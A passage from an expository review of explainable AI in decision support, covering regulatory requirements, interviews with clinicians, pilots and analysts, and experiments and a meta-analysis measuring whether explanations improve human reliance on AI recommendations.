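The share of alarms that are right on a particular ward is information about the tool's performance. The fact that it forecasts an alarm, not an illness, is information about its purpose. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and heatmaps describe only part of its process, because they show how the model treated one case but not whether that treatment suits the case. The costs of errors and the nurse's own observations don't fit well under performance, purpose or process. They concern the decision more than the machine, which may be one reason designers of AI systems overlook them.

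Information about how a system reached its recommendation is especially useful when there is no record of how often the system is right. One of the airline pilots had experienced four or five diversions in twelve years, too few to judge the reliability of diversion software from experience. An account of the software's reasoning might then be the best evidence available. Such information can also reveal a weakness, as it did when LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow. But the reader has to infer the weakness, and usually cannot tell from the explanation how often it leads to a wrong answer.

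### What regulators require

*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which separates operational explainability, for the people who use a system, from development explainability, for designers and auditors. The agency's definition calls for understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, on "how an AI application produces its results". SHAP gives an account of how results are produced, but someone else has to make it relevant and timely. The EU AI Act covers more than how a system produces its results. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output and override it. It mentions interpretation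 tools only as an example of what may help, so Bergomi and colleagues go beyond this wording when they write that the Act will require every clinical AI system to explain its reasoning. The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation from the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026) moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

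The American test for medical software comes closest to covering the missing information. Software that advises health professionals can escape regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind the software, so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their own patients. It also recommends reporting the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable, and alerting the clinician to missing or corrupted inputs. Attribution methods provide none of this information. The FDA adds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis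 for a recommendation. Developers may still sell such software, but as a regulated device.

### What professionals ask for

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units between February and July 2024. Eleven had used decision-support software, but none of it was AI-based. The participants valued explanations, particularly for complicated patients and less experienced staff, but they cared more about accuracy. Six said they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. One senior nurse said that an alarm deserves attention even if the explanation is not great, because staff have to find out what is happening to the patient anyway. Six also wanted to see how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing, and saw little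 use in being told that a patient had been in hospital for a long time.

The researchers also showed the clinicians conflicting explanations for two real patients, listing the top three factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that set off the alarm, but the second method's list omitted it. For the other patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. These conflicts did not trouble the clinicians much. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation would prompt them to review the patient and that they would weigh it against everything else they knew. Three said that different evidence can lead to the same decision.

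That is a sensible attitude to an alarm that only prompts somebody to go and look. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had a harder task, since they had to decide which explanation to believe. However, all the predictions in the Australian scenarios were correct, so the interviews do not show how the clinicians would have reacted to a false alarm with a convincing explanation. They could tolerate a conflict if the alarm was accurate, but at the bedside nobody knows yet whether it is.

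Some of their other answers are concerning. Twelve said they would trust the tool more if it agreed with their own reasoning. An explanation that matches a doctor's expectations is reassuring, but the prediction may still be wrong, and a suppressor can make a sound model look absurd. Three wanted ambiguous factors kept off the screen, and a senior doctor wondered whether information out of context would only make a clinician less certain, though that might sometimes be the right result.

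Rahman and colleagues report broadly similar findings from earlier interviews with clinicians. Barda and colleagues found that an explanation's value depends on its context, and Panigutti and colleagues found that explanations could help novices avoid mistakes. In several studies, clinicians were reluctant to adopt systems that ignored the patient's wider situation. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as people become familiar with a tool. This is plausible, but they interviewed each person about a mock-up and did not track its use over time, so the conclusion rests on what the clinicians expected.

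Intelligence officials were more demanding. Hughes and colleagues, at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an imaginary threat to an election, using invented outputs from a machine-learning classifier. The officials examined these outputs much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. A minority asked about the system's past use, evaluation and training. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why. They would have used its output to start an investigation, but would not have taken high-stakes action based on that output alone.

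Confirmation from an independent source is different from an explanation. If a classifier and an intercepted message both point to the same plot, the message is new evidence, whereas a chart of the classifier's inputs only describes the classifier. Confirmation takes time, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that checking outputs by hand could use up the time that AI saves. They propose that analysts study the detailed error rates and condense them into two measures, the model's accuracy and its historical consistency, and then into one confidence rating for the decision-maker. This would spare a minister the technical detail, but a single rating could hide that a model is reliable in one region and poor in another. The officials knew that researchers were watching and may have been more careful than usual.

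Storath and colleagues interviewed only three pilots, but all of them also wanted to know where the AI's information came from, and one suggested links to the original documents. None was interested in the AI's inner workings. Two of the pilots came from airlines and one had a background in fighter aircraft, and they averaged 6,833 flying hours. In two-hour video sessions, each pilot described a difficult diversion and then discussed two mock-ups. The first displayed a table of nearby airports with warnings about particular entries. The second ranked the airports and showed how the pilot's own criteria had led to the ranking. Two pilots found the first mock-up more transparent, even though its summary of an airport's problems revealed nothing about the algorithm.

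The pilots were also unwilling to work out how much to trust the software during an emergency. One said that this would take more of his attention than making the decision himself. They understandably wanted a system that was already reliable, but no developer can fully guarantee that, least of all for events such as a sudden no-fly zone. Storath and colleagues describe this as work in progress, and three people are too few to represent a profession. However, the pilots' lack of interest in algorithms is not unusual. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, a doctoral thesis that draws on literature from several disciplines, Simkute (2024) concludes that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to the task.

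Professionals want explanations when they have to account for a decision to someone else. Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed air traffic controllers to imagine that an AI system had found two aircraft on conflicting paths and proposed a solution. The controllers then considered 11 reasons for wanting an explanation. All eight would need one to write a report, and seven would need one to justify the decision to a supervisor. Six would want one to learn from the system or to understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. They were less likely to want one when they already agreed with the advice, even though a controller and an AI system can make the same mistake.

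Anti-money-laundering teams divide along similar lines. At one European financial institution that introduced machine learning to monitor transactions, investigators and data scientists worked closely with the system and came to trust it through familiarity. Trust influenced whether people used the explanations, but the explanations did not produce that trust. Investigators and data scientists used explanations to support decisions and improve the system, while compliance managers and auditors, who were further from the daily work, used them mainly for oversight and documentation. An explanation that satisfies an auditor months later may therefore be of little use to an investigator with a queue of alerts. Similarly, one of the airline pilots said that if something went wrong, a screenshot from a certified system could help him defend his decision in court, which gives a pilot a reason to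 follow the software even when he doubts it.

### Preferences and decisions

What people ask for is weak evidence of what would improve their decisions. They may prefer whatever is quickest to read, and in an interview they don't find out whether their judgment was right.

Bergomi and colleagues had ten clinicians, five in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases, each review ten real patient cases from the COVID-19 project in Pavia. After watching a training video, the clinicians saw predictions for each patient with three kinds of explanation: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that imitated the model near that case, and a Bayesian network, a separate model that people can inspect directly. They rated how easy each explanation was to understand and how far it helped them "take a proper decision". SHAP scored highest on both and was the overall favourite, though the emergency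 doctors were more divided, choosing it in 44 percent of cases and the decision tree in 36 percent. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each tree.

The researchers chose the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong but still agreed with 86 percent of all the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72 percent of the wrong ones. The two clinicians who called themselves sceptical of AI agreed 90 percent of the time, so their stated attitude did not predict how much they relied on it. The three who were familiar with AI agreed less often, between 70 and 80 percent of the time.

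These figures probably exaggerate the number of medical mistakes. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and many of these cases seem to have been borderline. The clinicians gave their judgment only after seeing all three explanations, so it is unclear which one influenced them. There was also no comparison with predictions shown without explanations, which the clinicians might have agreed with just as often.

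## How explanations change reliance, and how to measure it

An agreement rate, such as the 86 percent in Pavia, combines agreement with correct predictions and agreement with wrong ones. A doctor who becomes more willing to agree will accept more correct predictions and, usually, more wrong ones, so an experiment has to count the two separately.

### Four outcomes and one formula

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or override it, which makes four possible outcomes. When a task has only two options, such as accepting or rejecting a payment, appropriate reliance always produces the correct decision, so the accuracy of the person and the AI together depends on three numbers:

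team accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × O

Here p is the share of recommendations that are right, F is the share of right recommendations that the person follows, and O is the share of wrong recommendations that the person overrides. With more than two options, the person can override a wrong recommendation and choose another wrong option, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that reliance and accuracy are only loosely connected. Suppose a system is right on seven of ten cases and a person follows its recommendation on seven. If the person follows the seven right recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person instead follows all three wrong recommendations and overrides three right ones, only four decisions are correct. A researcher who measured only how often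 people followed the AI would record 70 percent either way.

Measuring only accuracy is also misleading. A person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones follows both at the same rate, A. Then F is A and O is 1 − A, and the formula becomes

team accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A

If a system is right 70 percent of the time, a person who blindly follows 70 percent of its recommendations can expect 58 percent accuracy. Following 90 percent of them just as blindly raises that by eight points, to 66 percent, although the person is no better at spotting errors. Whenever the system is right more than half the time, more agreement means more accuracy, until the person follows every recommendation and matches the system's accuracy.

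Someone who overrides a system too often will be less accurate than the system alone, even if they catch every error. For example, if the system is right 90 percent of the time and they override more than a fifth of its recommendations, their accuracy will fall below 90 percent.

### A test with used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 real listings, with photographs, specifications and advice from a language model. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers selected the listings so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time.

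Each of the four groups of 60 participants saw a different display. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. A third saw the overall verdict and an explanation of it. The last saw all three verdicts, each with a short written explanation. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of all decisions.

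| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode right advice | Followed wrong advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| With separate verdicts | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| With an explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

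From the plainest display to the richest, the rate of following right advice (F) rose from 67.8 to 77.4 percent, while the rate of overriding wrong advice (O) fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent. The formula turns these rates back into accuracy:

0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8 = 61.8

0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4 = 66.9

Accuracy therefore rose by about five points, but people caught fewer of the AI's errors. To see whether people had become better at telling good advice from bad, Mishra and colleagues plotted each display with F on the horizontal axis and O on the vertical axis. From the plainest display to the richest, F rises by 9.6 points and O falls by 8.4, a slope of −0.88.

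If people simply agreed more often with all advice, each one-point rise in following right advice (F) would come with a one-point fall in overriding wrong advice (O), giving a slope of −1. The observed slope is close to −1, so the richer display worked almost exactly like a general increase in agreement. Accuracy still rose because the slope is much shallower than −3, the slope along which accuracy stays constant. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a one-point change in F affects accuracy as much as a three-point change in O.

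If people had followed advice 9.6 percentage points more often, regardless of its quality, their accuracy would have reached 66.6 percent. Getting better at telling good advice from bad therefore accounts for at most 0.3 of the 5.1 points they gained. No group came near the 75 percent accuracy it would have reached by always following the advice.

The same shift in behaviour would lower accuracy if the AI were right on fewer than 47 percent of cases, which can happen when a company sends only its hardest cases to human reviewers. Even with this AI, the shift would do more harm than good if following a wrong verdict were more than about 3.4 times as harmful as overriding a right one.

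Written explanations did less harm than separate verdicts. Across the two displays with explanations, people followed 74.6 percent of the right advice, compared with 69.9 percent without explanations, and overrode 37.7 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0 percent. The difference in overrides could easily be due to chance. Each person saw only about four listings with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in either direction in how often people caught errors.

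### What the person would have decided alone

The car buyers saw the advice from the start, so some of those who followed it would have reached the same verdict without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people to decide twice, once before they see the recommendation and once after. They then count only the cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's answer differ:

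relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched) ÷ (all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person did not switch) ÷ (all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong)

Suppose the fraud analyst alone judges 80 of 100 payments correctly and the model judges 85 correctly. Both are right on 70 payments and both are wrong on 5, so only the model is right on 15 and only the analyst is right on 10. If the analyst switches to the model's answer on 6 of the 15 and keeps their own on 7 of the 10, relative AI reliance is 40 percent and relative self-reliance is 70 percent. The analyst's final score is 70 + 6 + 7 = 83, two fewer than the model alone. The ordinary rate of following correct recommendations would be 76 out of 85, or 89 percent,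 which looks impressive, but the analyst was already right on 70 of those 76 payments.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half saw only the AI's advice, and half also saw LIME highlights on the words that had influenced it. With the highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6 to 38.9 percent. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 percent, but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people did not simply follow the AI more. However, the reported statistics are also compatible with a fall in self-reliance of up to about ten points, which is about as large as the gain in AI reliance.

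A better reason to believe them is that the advice in this experiment was wrong half the time. When p is 50 percent, the term (2p − 1) is zero, so blind agreement cannot raise accuracy. Participants with highlights still improved by 2.5 points after seeing the advice, while those without highlights got 1.6 points worse, a significant difference. The highlights seem to have helped people a little in telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They did not produce complementarity, because the final accuracy of 56.3 percent was not significantly higher than the participants' accuracy alone.

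Asking for two decisions has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in much real work nobody makes an independent decision before the AI's advice appears, and that people may cling to their first answer. Answering first may also make people think harder, which is the idea behind cognitive forcing, so the measurement can change the behaviour it records.

A more basic objection is to judging reliance by how each case turned out. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical AI recommendations. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the recommendation counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no one could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI on cases where it is likely to do better than the person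 would. This standard is fairer to the person, but applying it requires good estimates of how often the AI and the person each make mistakes on that type of case. Over many cases, counting outcomes still shows whether a display improved decisions, provided the comparison group faced similar cases.

### Information the person has not used

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) starts from what the best possible decision-maker could do with an explanation. It describes a decision by its unknown state (for example, whether a patient has a disease), the available actions, and a score for each combination of action and state. This decision-maker knows how often each state occurs with each piece of information, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. The value of a piece of information is how much it raises the decision-maker's expected score.

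In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores, say, 0.5. Suppose 40 percent of patients have the disease. Without further information, a biopsy scores 0.4 on average, so the doctor should do nothing. Now suppose a scan looks suspicious in half the patients, and 70 percent of those have the disease, compared with 10 percent of the others. The doctor should perform a biopsy on the patients with suspicious scans, for an average of 0.7, and do nothing for the rest, for 0.5. The scan therefore raises the overall average by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6.

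The ideal doctor would gain nothing from a heatmap of the same scan, because an algorithm computes it from the scan and the model's prediction, and the doctor has already learned everything possible from both. Guo and colleagues prove that the same is true of any explanation computed from inputs and a prediction that an ideal decision-maker already has. If the ideal doctor can see all the model's inputs, the prediction adds nothing either.

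Real doctors are not ideal decision-makers, so the proof leaves two ways an explanation could help them. It can draw out useful information on the screen that they missed or misjudged, or it can tell them about inputs they could not see. Researchers can estimate in advance how much an explanation could help by measuring how well people decide without it, then calculating how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with both those decisions and the explanation. Measuring the actual benefit requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to see the explanation or not.

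Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their own judgments captured only about a fifth of the improvement that an ideal reader could have achieved. This left plenty of room for explanations to help, and LIME heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points, while showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what the participants' own decisions already captured, and the effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. The researchers could have learned from a pilot without explanations that there was little to gain in this second experiment.

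One result from the hotel reviews does not fit this account well. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points, nearly as much as real heatmaps did. Random highlights contain no information about a review, but they may have made people read more carefully, or made the system look more competent and so increased agreement with it.

### Answers a person can check

According to Fok and Weld, an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. In their main example, an AI's answer is that a maze has a way through, and its explanation is a line drawn from the entrance to the exit. Finding a route may take minutes, but following the line takes seconds, and a line that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. Many problems in computer science similarly have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

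Even an inaccurate system can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld describe an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 percent of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. A person who is 80 percent accurate alone can accept the right answers and classify the remaining images unaided, for a combined accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent. This is complementarity, because the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone.

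Whether people can check an answer depends more on the task than on the style of explanation. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, reading that sentence is enough to check the answer. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader has to read the whole review to find out that the writer hated the film.

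Feature attributions usually don't let a person verify an AI's answer. The reason given can be sensible even when the answer is wrong, or bad when the answer is right, so a person who rejects the reason still has to solve the problem from the beginning. Predictions of human behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, often can't be checked because the outcome has not happened yet. An explanation that is faithful to how the AI reached its answer does not solve this, and Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. If an AI guessed the exit of a maze and then drew a valid route to it, the route would not show how the AI chose the exit, but it would still prove the answer.

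To support the argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation helped people verify the AI's recommendation, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, which included the one done by the retailer's fraud analysts. In those three, the person and the AI also did better together when the person saw only the recommendation and a confidence score, with no explanation. However, Fok and Weld developed their theory to make sense of these experiments, and they decided themselves which explanations enabled verification. Several of their predictions are still conjectures. For example, they expect that a person deciding which of three exits is nearest would get little help from seeing one highlighted route, but would benefit from seeing the routes to all three.

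Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything. A general warning that a model is unreliable contains no information about a particular patient, but it may persuade a doctor to rely on what she can see for herself. The objection is logically sound, and the warning is a good example of trust-relevant information. But the objection does not show that ordinary feature attributions are useful, because they establish neither whether a given answer is right nor how often the model is wrong.

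### The cost of checking

People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. On this view, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier and a correct answer is worth the remaining effort.

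In one study, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. In the first experiment, some people saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. In 10-by-10 mazes, the route made no difference to overreliance, since people could find the exit themselves. It also made no detectable difference in 25-by-25 mazes, which the researchers had not expected. In 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

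The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people had to trace it square by square, and overreliance was no lower than with the answer alone. In another version, a route that crossed a wall turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw that version accepted a wrong answer, but the group had only 15 people.

As the theory predicts, overreliance fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a participant who checks an answer gains at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average at the higher rate, and 0.2 cents at the lower one. Mishra and colleagues paid their car buyers a fixed fee, which gave them no financial reason to examine an explanation closely.

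The mazes were a favourable test in that the AI's wrong routes always went through a wall, so anyone who looked could see the error. When a fraud model wrongly clears a payment, the error isn't visible in this way. The analyst may have to call the customer to discover it, and an explanation that lists six features doesn't make that check any faster.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) also offers direct evidence that people put little effort into reading explanations. Online participants predicted which university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and chose again. In 44.8 percent of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87 percent of participants missed it.

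This was less careless than it sounds. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, and Spillner and colleagues accept that it was a poor test of attention. Participants took about half as long over their second choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 percent to 72.3 percent after they saw the AI's suggestion, and those who decided fastest did no worse than the rest. But the AI was right 73 percent of the time, so participants could have achieved nearly all of this by following its suggestion and ignoring the explanation. Skipping the explanation when the AI agrees also does nothing to correct mistakes that the person and the AI share.

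### Explanations as persuasion

A less hopeful view is that explanations mainly make people more willing to agree with the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people believed plausible written explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. The paper proposes using this tendency by showing supportive explanations only when a person's trust is low, which is meant to reduce underreliance without an equal rise in overreliance.

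The used-car experiment is an unusually clear example of persuasion. The researchers arranged the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether the photograph and specification verdicts agreed or conflicted. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right. But when the two verdicts agreed, showing them led people to follow right advice more often (80.0 percent, up from 70.8) and override wrong advice less often (25.0 percent, down from 37.5). When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. People treated agreement as confirmation, even though both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues did not record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts on each listing, so people may not have noticed the conflicts, or may not have known what to make of them.

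The four outcomes should change differently depending on whether an explanation persuades people or helps them check the advice. If it only persuades, people follow right advice more often and override wrong advice less often, by about the same amount (a slope of about −1). If it helps them check, they override wrong advice more often and still follow right advice as often as before. The used-car results fit the first pattern, and the large-maze results fit the second. The hotel-review results fall between the two, with at most a small improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

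The accounts are therefore compatible, and much of the disagreement comes from whether the AI's errors show signs that the reader can recognise. If they do, and checking takes little effort, an explanation can expose them. Otherwise, the explanation for a wrong recommendation looks as reasonable as any other, and the most likely effect is that people agree with the AI more often. Mishra and colleagues interpret their own results similarly, saying that the explanations showed buyers how the system had reached its verdict but gave them no new evidence about the car. Most operational decisions concern uncertain outcomes and leave little time for checking, so explanations seem more likely to persuade people than to expose errors.

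More agreement with the AI can still be useful if the AI is better than the person at making the decision. But a company that wants more agreement could show people the system's track record, or it could automate the decision. It should not count the extra agreement as human oversight.

### Why easier measures mislead

Counting the four outcomes requires known correct answers and enough wrong recommendations to study. It is much easier to ask people whether they liked an explanation or trusted the system, or to test whether they can predict the model's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tests whether these easier measures favor the same explanation as measures taken when people make real decisions.

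In one experiment, people looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave them answers that were correct 75 percent of the time, along with either four plates it had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Either explanation could reveal an error. In one case, the list included avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

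In the first online experiment, participants predicted the AI's answer from the explanation, and they preferred the similar plates and trusted them more. In the second, participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they recognised the AI's errors better when they saw the similar plates. A designer who asked users of the working system which version they liked would therefore have chosen the one with which they missed more of the AI's errors.

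People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can ignore it when making a decision. The first experiment also told participants the true fat content, which someone making a real decision would not know. Someone could learn to predict a fraud model's output perfectly, including its mistakes, and still be unable to tell which payments are fraudulent.

Stated trust is only loosely related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which the correlation between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so stated reliance accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in following advice. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the system, and those who used its explanations tended to report more. One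 participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". On a questionnaire, that distrust would count against the system, although designers should want users to check. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, so a trust survey would have missed the change in behaviour.

Explanations can also easily create unwarranted trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when a misleading explanation hid the bias as when a truthful one revealed it. They also cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse. Satisfaction still affects whether staff will use a tool at all, but measuring it cannot replace counting right and wrong decisions.

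Buçinca and colleagues also ran an in-person study in which participants explained their reasoning aloud as they judged the meals. The study helped to explain why people preferred one type of explanation, but talking aloud seemed to make them think harder than they would have alone. The same may be true of the two Pavia clinicians who thought aloud, so a busy doctor might spend even less time on a SHAP chart than they did.

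## The average effect of explanations in controlled experiments

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations in a setting where it seemed they could help. Online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as people working alone. Some people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer, of its top two answers, or of one or two depending on the case. People and the AI did better together than either alone, but the explanations added no measurable improvement. They raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly persuade people to accept the AI's answer.

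*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses this experiment and finds that participants lost little by relying on the AI too much or too little overall. This suggests that they mostly needed help telling when the AI would be right or wrong.

Other experiments found clear benefits, and some found harm. A meta-analysis averages such results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

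### Haag's two comparisons

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, searched three databases, followed up citations, and kept 27 articles that report 33 studies. Each study had to measure how many decisions people got right, show the explanation while they were deciding, and assign different people to different displays. Haag left out experiments in which people only predicted the model's output. The outcome is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations:

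effect = (average score with explanations − average score in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

The first comparison covers about 4,600 participants. People who saw recommendations with explanations did better than people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). This is a sizeable gain, but as in the experiment with the anaesthetists, the recommendation alone may have produced it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of explanations. Suppose people get 60 cases in 100 right alone, 66 with a recommendation, and 65 with a recommendation and an explanation. Adding the explanation leads to one fewer correct decision, yet a comparison with unaided people would show a gain of five.

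The second comparison, with 7,706 participants, isolates the effect of explanations by using AI support without them as the baseline. The effect is 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. The effect stays between 0.08 and 0.10 whichever single study Haag removes.

The practical size of a 0.09 effect depends on how much people's scores vary. In Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, participants got 66.1 percent of decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points. With that spread, 0.09 corresponds to about one percentage point, or one more correct decision per hundred. The table applies the same conversion to Haag's other comparisons with AI-only support.

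| Studies | Effect | 95% interval | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.6 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 1.2 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 3.1 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 1.2 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 0.8 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | −0.2 |

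Haag rated the risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers matters such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they later excluded any. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The benefit was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias, and it was not statistically significant in the low-risk group. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall effect drops to 0.07 and its interval just includes zero. The row for "some concerns" needs caution because its interval includes zero, which is inconsistent with the p-value of 0.02 that Haag reports for it. Haag was also fairly lenient, counting a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan.

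The low-risk studies are compatible with a gain of 1.5 points or a loss of about half a point, so these results do not prove that explanations have no effect.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attribution is the only type whose interval excludes zero, but its interval is by far the narrowest, and chance could easily explain the differences between the three averages. The counterfactual group is also mixed, since it includes rules that list which features keep a prediction from changing.

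Even a real gain of one percentage point in accuracy would not show that people had become better at spotting the AI's errors. They could have agreed with the AI more often, as in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, an increase of two percentage points in agreement would be enough to produce that gain. Haag's meta-analysis pools overall accuracy, so it cannot show which of the two happened.

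### How many people a trial needs

An effect of 0.09 is too small for almost any single experiment to find. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level, which requires

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²

For an effect of 0.09, this gives 1,936 people with explanations and another 1,936 without. For the effect of 0.05 in the low-risk studies, it gives about 6,300 per group. An effect of 0.52 needs only 58 per group, which helps to explain why researchers so easily find that people do better with AI and explanations than with neither.

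Haag's second comparison combines 68 estimates, each based on an average of about 113 people. Nearly all of these experiments were too small to detect the estimated average effect on their own.

Most trials with professionals are smaller still. The online retailer could provide only three fraud analysts. A trial with 30 doctors per group could reliably detect only a gain of about eight points or more, again assuming a spread of 11. If the true gain were one point, such a trial would usually find nothing. Any gain it did find would have to exceed five points to be statistically significant. A null result from a small trial is therefore weak evidence that explanations don't help, and a large gain is probably exaggerated.

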